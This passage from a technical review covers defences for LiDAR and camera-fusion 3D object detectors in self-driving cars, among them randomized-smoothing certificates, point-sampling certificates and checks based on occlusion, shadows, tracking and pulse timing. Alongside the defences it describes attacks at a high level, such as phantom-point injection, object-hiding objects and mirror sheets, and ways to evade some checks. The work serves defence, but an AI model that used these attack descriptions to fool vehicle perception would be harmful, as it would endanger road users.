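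The defence was much less effective against false detections far from the object. MMF projects image features into 3D space, and if it matches a pixel with the wrong LiDAR point, the object's misleading colours can end up in a distant part of the scene. The detector may then report a vehicle there. Retraining can make the features more robust, but it doesn't correct the mismatch.

Lehner and others (2022) also trained a LiDAR detector on altered objects. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, their method deforms an object by moving its points along the laser's rays in the way that most disrupts the detector. Keeping each point on the path of the pulse that recorded it fits the sensor's geometry better than moving points freely in all directions. They aimed to help detectors work on unfamiliar data, such as recordings from another city or sensor, not to defend them against an attacker.

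## Certified robustness for 3D boxes

A certificate covers every change to the input within its limits, including those no tester has thought of, whereas testing an adversarially trained detector covers only the attacks tried.

The most direct proof would analyse the network itself to determine whether a harmful change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no such exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. PointPillars accepts up to 12,000 pillars of 100 points and computes 64 features for each point, so its first step alone can produce 77 million values. Cohen and colleagues instead used randomised smoothing, which requires no knowledge of the network's interior.

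### A vote over noisy copies

The smoothed classifier returns the winner of a vote over many noisy copies of the input x. The noise in each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the original classifier f gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If there are only two labels, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change δ with an l2 norm below

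R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. With more than two labels, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A belongs to the winning label and p_B to the runner-up.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the winning label with probability p around x, and worked out which one would suffer most when the attacker moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is a flat surface at right angles to δ. For p = 0.999, this surface lies 3.09σ from x. After the attacker's change, the winning label still has the probability

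Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case classifier does fail just beyond R.

In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of runs and allow for sampling error. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. Confirming that p is at least 0.999 with the same confidence takes about 6,900 runs that all agree. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of runs needed for a radius of 4σ at about 100,000.

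Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, in percent. With an l2 radius of 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

| Certified l2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the classifier less confident, which lowers p. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius grew with σ until σ reached a value between 0.5 and 1, then shrank.

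### One radius for a whole point cloud

For example, a network might only detect whether a LiDAR sweep contains a car. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to every coordinate, and the network classifies 99.9% of the noisy sweeps as containing a car, the certified radius is 0.1 × 3.09, or about 0.31 m.

This is the limit for all the points together, not for each one. If the attacker moves the points by distances d₁, d₂ and so on, the proof holds only while

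√(d₁² + d₂² + …) < 0.31 m.

If n points each move the same distance d, the radius R limits n to R²/d², rounded down. *PointCert* (2023) uses this formula to convert a radius into a number of points.

| Points moved | Certified distance for each point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 cm |
| 38 | 5 cm |
| 500 | 1.4 cm |
| 120,000 (a full KITTI sweep) | 0.9 mm |

If an attacker moves 500 points on one car by 5 cm each, the l2 norm of the change is √500 × 0.05, or 1.12 m, which is more than three times the certified radius. The PGD attacks on KITTI allowed every point in the sweep to move by 10 cm.

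The defender would need noise of 0.36 m per coordinate to cover the 1.12 m with the same p. Cohen and colleagues note that images tolerate more noise at higher resolution, because the content remains recognisable. But a pedestrian 50 m away consists of a few rows of points, and noise of this size would scatter them over an area wider than the person. The network could hardly give the right answer 99.9% of the time.

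This certificate doesn't cover point injection or removal at any noise level, because both change the number of points and so can't be written as x + δ. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore concludes that ordinary smoothing can certify robustness only against modified points.

### From a vote to a median

A vote works for labels, but box coordinates are continuous, so two noisy runs rarely give exactly the same ones. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar et al., 2020) solved this problem for 2D detectors and presents its method as the first certified defence for object detection.

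The obvious replacement for a vote is the average over all noisy runs. It gives a weak guarantee because the bound depends on the full range that a coordinate could take. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide, the average position of a box edge is 500, the noise is σ = 0.25, and the attacker's change has a norm of at most ε = 0.36. The guaranteed interval then runs from

1,000 · Φ(−0.36/0.25) = 75 to 1,000 · Φ(0.36/0.25) = 925,

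even if every noisy run put the edge within a few pixels of 500.

Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. They proved that the median after an attack stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs before it:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

With the same ε and σ, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 7.5% of the noisy runs put the edge left of pixel 497 and 7.5% put it right of pixel 504, no permitted attack can move the median out of the interval from 497 to 504. The reason is the same as for two labels. Whether the edge is left of pixel 497 is a yes-or-no question, and a change of norm ε can raise the probability of "yes" from 7.5% to at most 50%.

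The percentiles make sense only if the program compares the same object across runs. But a detector reports a list of boxes, and noise can change their number and order. Chiang and colleagues grouped the boxes by label and by their position in a 3 by 3 grid, then sorted each group by location. That way, a dog that appears in only some runs doesn't shift the entries for the cars. They also cleaned each noisy image with a denoising network before running the detector, which needed no retraining.

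Each of a box's four edges now has a lower and an upper limit, which makes 16 extreme boxes. The program computes the IoU of each with the true box and takes the smallest. Chiang and colleagues counted a detection as certified if this worst-case IoU exceeded 0.5 and the label could not change. The table gives average precision in percent on MS-COCO, with 2,000 noisy runs per image.

| Detector | Ordinary, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified |
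|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

The smoothed detectors lost at least a third of their clean accuracy, and their guarantee was 4% at best. The guarantee also covered only tiny changes, with a norm of up to 0.36. That is enough to change one colour value by 92 on the scale of 0 to 255, but a faint change to a whole photograph can have a norm of about 12.

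The true robustness is probably higher than 4%. When Chiang and colleagues ran the DAG attack against the smoothed YOLOv3, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude the bound is loose. However, their attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger one might have reduced recall further.

The number of outputs also makes certification difficult. A guarantee with 99.9% confidence is wrong at most once in a thousand, but PointPillars has roughly 110,000 candidate boxes, so a separate guarantee for each could leave 110 of them wrong. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) met this problem in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* when certifying a label for every pixel. They corrected for the number of tests and let the network abstain wherever the winning label was too uncertain. This gave a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes,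 a dataset of street scenes.

Abstaining is less useful for boxes than for segmentation. The segmentation network of Fischer and colleagues abstained mainly at the boundaries between classes, and a street scene is still readable when the outlines of the cars are blank. But a detector has to locate those outlines, and a planner can't do much with a car whose edges are unknown.

### Extending the proof to fusion detectors

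*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied median smoothing to 3D boxes and to detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. The goal was to prove that a detector still finds the vehicle ahead when that vehicle turns or its distance changes.

They give three reasons why ordinary smoothing doesn't fit this task. First, it adds the same noise to every input number, although pixel values and point coordinates need different noise. Second, turning a car changes many pixels and points, so the l2 norm of the change far exceeds any certified radius, and no simple formula describes the new image as a function of the angle. Third, existing proofs cover labels and single numbers, but benchmarks score a 3D box by its IoU with the true box.

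To deal with the first problem, Huang and colleagues give the image noise of size σ_x and the point cloud noise of size σ_p. If the image changes by at most M_x and the point cloud by at most M_p, both measured as l2 norms, the median stays above the percentile

q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

The formula divides each sensor's change by that sensor's noise level and then combines the two results. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same noise level for both sensors, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting, so the results don't show whether using different levels helps. If the coordinates are in metres, the noise is 25 or 50 cm, at least twelve times the error of KITTI's scanner.

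For the second problem, they divide the range of angles or distances into small cells. If a car has 500 LiDAR points, each 1.5 m from its vertical axis, turning it by 30° moves every point by 78 cm, and the total norm is 17 m. A 0.1° turn moves each point by 2.6 mm, which reduces the norm to 6 cm, and noise of 25 cm can cover that. If we ignore the image, q is 0.41, so the program uses the 41st percentile of the noisy outputs instead of the median.

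The program therefore splits the range from −30° to 30° into 600 cells of 0.1°. At the start of each cell, it renders the scene, runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies, and records the confidence score at percentile q. The lowest of the 600 scores is the guaranteed minimum for every angle in the range, including those the program did not render.

This step assumes that, within a small enough cell, no two versions of the scene differ by more than the versions at the cell's ends. Huang and colleagues couldn't prove this. They checked it on randomly chosen pairs of angles and distances, but their plots cover only images. The mathematics also treats the point cloud as N points that move with the car. A real scanner would hit a turned car in new places, perhaps with more or fewer returns, and the formula doesn't account for that.

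### From seven intervals to one overlap

The percentile formula gives one interval for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box: three for position, three for size and one for heading. The 16 extreme boxes of the 2D method have no simple counterpart in 3D, because a rotated box can have its worst overlap at a heading between the ends of the interval.

Huang and colleagues instead divide the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union:

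IoU ≥ h₁ (a_min − o_min) / (V_true + V_max − h₂ (a_max − o_max)).

V_true is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of the largest possible predicted box. The areas a_min and a_max are the footprints of the smallest and largest predicted boxes. To get o_min and o_max, the program draws a shape around the footprint at every possible position and heading, then measures how much of this shape lies outside the true footprint. h₁ and h₂ are the smallest possible vertical overlaps for the two boxes.

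The bound is safe but pessimistic. Consider the car 4 m long and 1.6 m wide again, with a predicted box that is exact except for an uncertainty of 0.5 m forwards or backwards. In the worst case the IoU is 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The formula subtracts the overhang at both ends, although a box can't stick out at the front and the back at once. The footprint is 6.4 m² and the possible overhang 1.6 m², so the guaranteed IoU is

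4.8 / (6.4 + 6.4 − 4.8) = 0.6.

The box would always pass KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars, but this bound can't prove it.

### What Huang and colleagues certified

Huang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to create 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for shifting, each with one vehicle ahead of the car. The scenes varied in vehicle colour and in whether they included buildings and pedestrians. The images measured only 64 by 87 pixels. They tested a camera-based detector (MonoCon), a LiDAR-based detector (SECOND) and two fusion detectors (CLOCs and FocalsConv). All four found the vehicle in every unaltered scene.

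The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the smoothed detector met each condition at every angle up to 30° in either direction. "Tested" is the result of trying 6,000 angles, and "certified" is what the proof guarantees.

| Detector | Confidence at least 0.8, tested | Confidence at least 0.8, certified | IoU at least 0.5, tested | IoU at least 0.5, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 80.65 | 75.81 | 3.23 | 0.00 |
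| SECOND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 54.84 | 0.00 |
| CLOCs | 50.00 | 50.00 | 98.39 | 53.23 |
| FocalsConv | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For rotation, Huang and colleagues report 100% certified detection with FocalsConv and 53.23% certified IoU with a different detector, CLOCs. FocalsConv always detected a vehicle with high confidence, but in every scene its box overlapped the true one by less than half at some angle. The detection certificate uses the highest confidence among all boxes labelled as a vehicle, wherever they are, so it doesn't show that the detector located the vehicle correctly. The 53.23% means that CLOCs had a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5 in 33 of the 62 scenes, not that its IoU was 0.53.

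The paper gives conflicting figures for the advantage over single-sensor detectors. The main text gives gains of 25.19 and 53.23 percentage points for rotation, but the first should be 24.19, since FocalsConv scores 100% and MonoCon scores 75.81%. The abstract gives a maximum gain of 48.39 points, which matches the IoU result for shifting but is smaller than the 53.23-point gain for rotation.

At smaller angles, fusion may have no advantage in IoU. In the main results, SECOND has a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 100% of scenes for turns of up to 20°, compared with 69.35% for CLOCs. But in an appendix, SECOND's figure is 0% for turns of up to 10° in 15 of the same scenes. These results can't both be right for the same detector and noise level. SECOND also scored 0% with twice the noise, so the appendix may have mixed two settings.

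The certified detection rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. SECOND's rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.8 but 100% at 0.2, so the 0% doesn't mean that it missed the vehicle. At 0.2, all four detectors were above 90%.

The IoU threshold matters even more. Under rotation, the share of certified scenes fell to zero for every detector at a threshold of about 0.6, so none would have any certified scenes at the 0.7 threshold that KITTI and Waymo use for vehicles. Part of the reason is that the bound is pessimistic. At a threshold of 0.5, CLOCs passed the test in 98.39% of scenes but was certified in only 53.23%, whereas for confidence scores the test and certification results nearly agreed.

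In the shifting scenes, the vehicle was 10 to 15 m away. CLOCs had a certified detection rate of 61.29% and a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 48.39% of scenes, while the other three had no certified IoU. FocalsConv's tested and certified detection rates were both 0%. Its confidence dropped below 0.8 at some distance in every scene, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be because it depends heavily on image features.

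These findings about ordinary traffic are useful, but Huang and colleagues misleadingly call the changes attacks. A car that turns by 20° or drives 3 m further ahead is still a normal car, and nobody has optimised its surface or its LiDAR points to deceive the detector. The certificate doesn't cover a patch on that car, an object on its roof or fake points from an attacker's laser. In principle, the percentile formula would also cover small malicious edits to both sensors' data, with M_x and M_p as the attacker's limits, but Huang and colleagues report no such experiment. The limits would be as tight as in the 500-point example.

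### 600,000 runs for one scene

A rotation certificate takes 600,000 runs per scene, with 1,000 noisy runs in each of 600 cells. PointPillars can process 62 sweeps a second, so this would take 2.7 hours per scene and a week for all 62 scenes. A shift certificate takes 500,000 runs per scene.

Huang and colleagues reply that developers can do this work before the car goes on sale, and that the smoothed detector is efficient afterwards. Doing the work before sale is reasonable for a safety test. But the guarantee applies to the median over many noisy runs, so the car has to compute that median while driving. At ten sweeps a second, PointPillars has time for only six runs per sweep instead of 1,000, and the median of six may be far from the median in the proof.

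A certificate from the simulator also applies only to the scene it was computed for. Computing one requires rendering the vehicle at hundreds of angles and knowing its true box, and neither is possible for a car that has just appeared on a real road.

### Certificates that count points

Liu and colleagues designed PointGuard for the changes that ordinary smoothing can't handle. It measures an attack by the number of points that the attacker modifies, adds or deletes:

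size = max(|T|, |T*|) − |T ∩ T*|,

where T is the original cloud, T* the altered one, and the bars count points. The distance a point moves doesn't matter, so the guarantee covers points that appear metres away from any real surface.

PointGuard draws many random samples of k points from the cloud, classifies each sample and takes a vote, instead of adding noise. If the attacker changes only a few points, most samples contain none of them. With a cloud of 1,000 points, 30 altered points and k = 16, about 61% of the samples are clean, which can be enough for the correct label to win the vote.

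On ModelNet40, a dataset of single objects, an attacker who could change any 30 points reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, PointNet, to 0%. PointGuard with samples of 16 points had a certified accuracy of 69.7%, and randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise had 0%. *PointCert* gives a deterministic guarantee, without the small chance of error that comes from random sampling.

Both methods certify one label for one object. A driving scene is much harder because small objects must keep enough points after sampling to be detected. Suppose an attacker injects 60 points, as in the first laser attack on Apollo. More than half of the samples will contain none of these points only if each sample includes less than about 1.15% of the sweep, or some 1,380 of KITTI's 120,000 points. A car a few metres ahead with 2,000 points would keep about 23, and an object with 100 points would keep one.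 The majority vote would reject the phantom, but the detector would also miss distant pedestrians. Newer spoofing devices inject thousands of points, which would require far smaller samples.

Sampling also can't help when a removal attack deletes nearly all the points on an object, because no sample of the remaining points contains enough of the object to detect it. A certificate for detection would have to exclude such attacks or use another sensor.

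### Patches and several sensors

Chiang and colleagues suggested extending their work to patches, which norms describe poorly. ObjectSeeker, by Chong Xiang and others, later provided a certificate for 2D detectors against patches that hide an object. It covers different parts of the image with large masks and runs an ordinary detector on each masked version. If one mask covers the whole patch and leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object. The developer can check in advance whether this works for every permitted patch position, without knowing which pattern the attacker will print.

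This patch certificate fits physical attacks better than an l2 radius does, because it allows any change to the colours inside the patch. But it only covers attacks that hide objects, so it doesn't rule out phantoms, such as the vehicles that AdvRoad's posters produce. It also applies to 2D boxes, which don't include distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that shift a 3D box along the line of sight.

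MMCert (2024) is designed for models with several kinds of input. It takes a vote over predictions made from random parts of each input. The guarantee allows the attacker to change a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels in a colour image and in a depth image. The experiments are on road segmentation and emotion recognition, not 3D boxes. Large patches would also be a problem, because a patch covering a tenth of a nearby car can change thousands of pixels, and most of the random samples would have to miss all of them.

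Recent work has also tried to measure the robustness of LiDAR detectors without a proof. In Hi-ALPS, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari point out that when an attack succeeds, it is unclear whether the detector was weak or the attack unusually strong. They therefore tested six detectors against a hierarchy of perturbations in which each level requires more robustness than the one before. Such a hierarchy makes detectors easier to compare and can be applied to full 3D detection, but passing a level shows only that a detector withstood the perturbations tested.

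## Checks by sensor physics, tracking and planning

An image classifier usually gets one picture and has nothing to compare it with. But a self-driving car's sensors record the same street many times a second, its cameras and LiDAR cover the same scene, and its laser pulses can't pass through solid objects. A program can use these facts to check a detector's boxes once the detector has produced them, without needing a norm or a fixed number of points.

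### Laser light behind a phantom car

Sun, Cao and colleagues, who found that detectors ignore occlusion, designed a defence called CARLO that uses the point cloud to check the detector's boxes for occlusion. A laser pulse travels until it hits something, so the space between the sensor and each point must be free, and the space behind the point is hidden. A real car stops the pulses at its near side, which leaves most of its box hidden. A phantom of 200 points accounts for only some of the pulses, and the rest pass through the box to the road or buildings behind.

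To measure this, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 cm on a side and computes

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box.

The researchers compared real KITTI cars with 600 simulated phantoms. The two ranges of f did not overlap, even when they allowed for errors in the detector's boxes. But tracing the pulses takes about 100 ms per vehicle. A quicker measure is

g = points behind the box / all points in the box's frustum.

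This takes about 5 ms on a graphics card, but points on the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore uses g for the clear cases and computes f only for the doubtful ones. It averages 8.5 ms per vehicle, so checking twelve vehicles one after another would take the whole 0.1 seconds between sweeps.

With phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead, CARLO reduced the average attack success rate to about 5.5%. It flagged about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it flagged were fake. That second percentage would be lower on the road, where attacks are much rarer than in the test data. If each test sweep contained one phantom, there could be up to one wrongly rejected vehicle in about 200 sweeps, or one every 20 seconds of normal driving at ten sweeps a second. Sun, Cao and colleagues checked these errors by hand and found that the rejected vehicles were all at least 40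 m away.

They also attacked CARLO with full knowledge of how it works. An attacker with 200 points can't hide much free space, so they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the phantom. This failed, but they tried only one of many possible strategies. They moved all the false points together as a block, which hardly changes the size of the box.

Hallyburton and colleagues found two other weaknesses in CARLO. Beyond the zone just in front of the car, simple phantoms succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. A phantom that first appears far away can therefore last for many sweeps before it is close enough for CARLO to reject. They also showed that false points behind a real vehicle can make the laser seem to have passed through it, so that CARLO rejects the real vehicle, which is usually more dangerous than accepting a phantom.

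Sun, Cao and colleagues also tried to make the detector account for occlusion. Their sequential view fusion (SVF) first analyses the scene from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where a car and the object hiding it appear next to each other. According to Guesmi and Shafique, SVF then adds a confidence score to each point. It lowered the average attack success rate to 2.3%. Two other networks that combined the LiDAR's view with a 3D view were as easy to fool as PointPillars, so adding this view was not enough by itself.

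SVF requires retraining. Sun, Cao and colleagues report that it doesn't reduce accuracy, but Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, report a noticeable drop. They also argue that CARLO works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists because it depends on the large boxes and dense points of vehicles.

### Testing for a shadow

Shadow-Catcher looks behind the box instead of inside it. A solid object leaves a region without points, like the shadow of a lamp-lit object. If the LiDAR is at height H and an object of height h stands at distance d, the shadow on flat ground has a length of

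l = d · h / (H − h).

With a LiDAR 1.73 m above the road, a child 1.2 m tall and 8 m away casts a shadow about 18 m long. An object that reaches the LiDAR's height or higher casts a shadow to the end of the sensor's range. Hau and colleagues manually checked 120 KITTI scenes and found shadows for 597 of 607 objects, including 41 of 45 pedestrians.

Real shadows aren't perfectly empty, because the box may be slightly wrong or a taller object may stand behind. The program therefore examines only the lowest 20 cm above the ground and gives each point in the shadow a weight. The weight is highest close to the object and along the shadow's centre line, and it falls exponentially towards the edges. The anomaly score is

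score = (average weight − lowest possible weight) / (1 − lowest possible weight),

and a score above 0.2 counts as suspicious. Because this is an average, one badly placed point can be enough to exceed the limit. A second stage therefore groups the points into clusters. Behind a phantom, the LiDAR still records the road, so the supposed shadow contains many clusters. In the test data, 86% of real shadows had none, compared with 4% of phantom ones.

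The first stage detected 94% of phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists placed 5 to 8 m ahead, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. With about five labelled objects per scene, that is about one false alarm every three sweeps before the second stage corrects any. Hau and colleagues say that most false alarms involve an object with a larger one right behind it, and that the program confirms the larger one. A car that braked for the larger object would still stop, but a little late.

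Shadow-Catcher took 3 to 6 ms for a real object and 17 to 20 ms for a phantom. The paper claims Shadow-Catcher is at least 2.17 times faster than CARLO, but the comparison uses the 100 ms that CARLO's slow test takes. CARLO as a whole averages 8.5 ms per vehicle, so it may well be faster for phantoms.

The researchers considered attackers who could inject up to 200 points. Between 5 and 10 m from the car, a patch of road 2 m square returned 859 points on average, too many for such an attacker to replace with a convincing shadow. Between 15 and 20 m it returned only 196, so they conservatively set the effective range at 10 m. They also calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a typical real object's shadow look like a phantom's.

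Both limits date from 2020. The 4,200 points reported for *PLA-LiDAR* in 2023 exceed the 1,295 that the patch of road returned even within 5 m. Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would be viable against an attacker who can match the LiDAR's density. An attacker still has to place those points accurately, which newer sensors make difficult.

### A shadow without an object

Hau and colleagues wrote that detectors learn from an object's points, not its shadow. But Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, found that a shadow alone can make some detectors report a car. They laid a flat mirror sheet on the road to deflect the laser pulses, leaving a gap in the point cloud.

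In simulation, PointPillars reported a car in nearly every sweep when the gap was 11 to 21 m away. SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND, did so from 8 to 23 m, while PointRCNN never did. Kobayashi and colleagues then used a stationary LiDAR to record 50 sweeps of a real mirror sheet at each of five distances. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
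|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND-IoU | 0 | 98 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover the stretch from 20 m to 5 m in 1.1 seconds, so PointPillars would probably report the phantom for a second at most.

The cause is the training labels. KITTI's annotators labelled cars they could identify in the camera image, even if the LiDAR had not detected them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points and about a tenth have ten or fewer. PointPillars trained on this data can learn that an empty region in the right surroundings is a car. The attack failed on versions trained on the nuScenes or Lyft driving datasets, where annotators labelled only objects with points. When the researchers relabelled KITTI in a similar way, the attack became much weaker. Developers could therefore prevent most of the problem by cleaning up the labels.

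BBValidator, which was proposed for detectors already in use, counts the points in each box and rejects any box with too few. It raises the bottom of the box slightly to exclude points from the road. With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a minimum of eight points, it removed the phantom in all 111 attacked sweeps. On clean KITTI data, average precision for cars was 77.29 without the check and changed by less than 0.02 at every setting.

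The change is surprisingly small given how many KITTI cars have ten points or fewer. PointPillars probably misses most of those cars anyway, so BBValidator has few correct boxes to reject. The change could be larger for a detector that is better at long range. The 111 sweeps also came from an attack that was not designed to evade the check. A laser attack or a small object on the road could put enough points in a phantom's box for BBValidator to accept it.

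Shadow-Catcher might do no better against the mirror sheet, because the gap resembles the shadow a real object would leave. CARLO tests for free space and BBValidator counts points, and both examine the box itself, so combining them with a shadow check would make a consistent phantom harder to produce. However, if the car rejected a box whenever any one check failed, it would also reject every real object that any of the checks wrongly flagged.

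### Finding a vehicle that the detector missed

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and BBValidator can only reject boxes, so they don't help when an attack hides a car. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the shadow test by searching the point cloud for empty regions and then locating the obstacle responsible for each one. A car with an adversarial object on its roof still blocks the laser and leaves a shadow, even if the detector draws no box around it.

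Another approach is to remove the adversarial object's points and run the detector again. RLDef, an online defence from 2024, extracts suspicious clusters in front of the vehicle and uses reinforcement learning to search for the points to delete. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a generative network. The network estimates the surface of the vehicle that might be inside the cluster. The defence treats any point too far from that surface as part of the adversarial object and deletes it before the detector runs.

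They tested these defences on KITTI scenes in which an attack had hidden the vehicle ahead. The AdvLoc attack places ordinary boards near the vehicle, while BALiDAR is a backdoor attack triggered by an object on the vehicle's roof. Smoothing is an older defence that evens out the shapes in a sweep. The table gives the percentage of hidden vehicles that each defence recovered.

| Defence | AdvLoc | BALiDAR | Seconds per sweep |
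|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 11.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Shadow search | 83.3 | 83.3 | 17 to 18 |
| RLDef, average over four distances | 82.9 | 78.3 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Generative network | 93.3 | 91.7 | 0.06 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 240 m during the shadow search, 35 m during a typical run of RLDef, and less than a metre while the generative network and the detector run. Across four attacks and four distance ranges, the generative network recovered 88% to 95% of the vehicles, while RLDef recovered 75% to 88%. Each figure comes from 60 sweeps, so a gap of five percentage points is a difference of only three sweeps.

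The generative network's training data included examples of all four attacks. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it on two attacks and tested it on the other two, it still recovered 87% to 92%. Training on random clusters of points instead of real attacks gave 72% to 90%, with the lowest figures at 40 to 50 m. These results are much better evidence of transfer than most adversarial training offers, although nobody had designed the test attacks to evade the network.

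The recovery rate leaves out false alarms, because it is measured only on sweeps where the attack succeeded. A luggage box on a car's roof also forms a cluster of points that doesn't fit the car's surface. Deleting it would usually be harmless, but deleting a pedestrian standing close to a car would be dangerous. The defence recovers only hidden vehicles, since the network has learned to rebuild vehicle surfaces. An attacker could try to keep the adversarial object close to the car's outline, so that fewer of its points stand out.

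### Objects don't appear from nowhere

A real car on an open road must have been nearby in the previous LiDAR sweep. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in the tenth of a second between sweeps. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a check based on this, called 3D-TC2, which compares detected objects with their expected motion across consecutive sweeps. It detected more than 98% of phantom cars on average.

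*ADoPT* (2023) applies the same idea to points instead of boxes and reports fewer false alarms and more detections than earlier methods. It covers phantoms injected into a single sweep. The paper suggests that the method could handle longer attacks by deleting false points as soon as it detects them, so that the next sweep can be compared with a clean one. The paper leaves attacks that remove objects to future work.

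Real objects can also appear suddenly, as when a child steps out from behind a parked van or a distant car comes into range. A temporal check that rejected every new object would endanger the people most at risk. An attacker could therefore start a phantom far away, or where a real object might plausibly emerge, and then move it smoothly. Attackers have tracked moving vehicles while injecting points, as You, Hau and Demetriou acknowledge.

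A slow attack is harder to carry out than a single burst, so forcing an attacker to use one improves security. But memory doesn't always protect the system. In the *ATLAS* tests, the tracking module made injection easier.

### Agreement between sensors and between vehicles

A car that the LiDAR detects within the camera's field of view should also appear in the camera image, so comparing the two can expose phantom cars. Hallyburton and colleagues found that many fusion algorithms accept fewer than 5% of phantoms when the attacker places them without regard to the camera. The comparison adds almost no delay, because the detector already processes data from both sensors. But it doesn't stop an attacker who places false points in line with a real vehicle, as viewed from the camera, or who attacks both sensors.

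Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on both sensors by inserting a picture of a pedestrian into a KITTI camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector was a version of PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR, so the points alone might have produced the detection. The researchers also modelled only the data an attack would produce, not the equipment or the effects of weather, camera filters and sensor timing.

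It is hard to strictly require sensors to agree, because they also disagree without an attack. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects. The LiDAR may return only a few points from a distant cyclist who is clear in the camera image.

Guesmi and Shafique describe FDII, a defence in which nearby vehicles exchange LiDAR data from their different viewpoints and look for discrepancies. A laser aimed at one car wouldn't usually create the same phantom object in another car's scan. But the check needs a second equipped vehicle with a view of the same spot, and it relies on that vehicle sending accurate data. Khan and colleagues list fabricated data from other vehicles as a separate attack.

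### Pulses that an attacker can't predict

LiDAR manufacturers can also make false echoes harder to create in the first place. A LiDAR calculates distance from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. One nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm. To place a false point accurately, an attacker has to know when the sensor sent its pulse. If the sensor shifts that moment at random by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false echo sent on a fixed schedule lands anywhere within a range of 15 m. A phantom car then breaks up into scattered points.

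Pulse fingerprinting goes further by giving the sensor's own pulses a recognisable pattern, and the sensor discards echoes that lack the pattern. Both methods work inside the LiDAR, before the point cloud exists, so they don't delay the detector or reduce its accuracy the way filters do.

In tests by Sato and colleagues, however, neither defence was enough to stop removal attacks. Software could add another layer of protection, and Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes a proposal to train it to recognise the signatures of spoofed reflections.

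None of this affects adversarial objects, or mirror sheets, which produce no false echo.

### What the tracker lets through

Before a detected box can affect braking, a tracker links boxes from successive sweeps into objects with a position and a speed. It usually waits for several detections before it reports a new object, and keeps a known object for a while after the detector loses it. This filters out many brief errors, whatever caused them.

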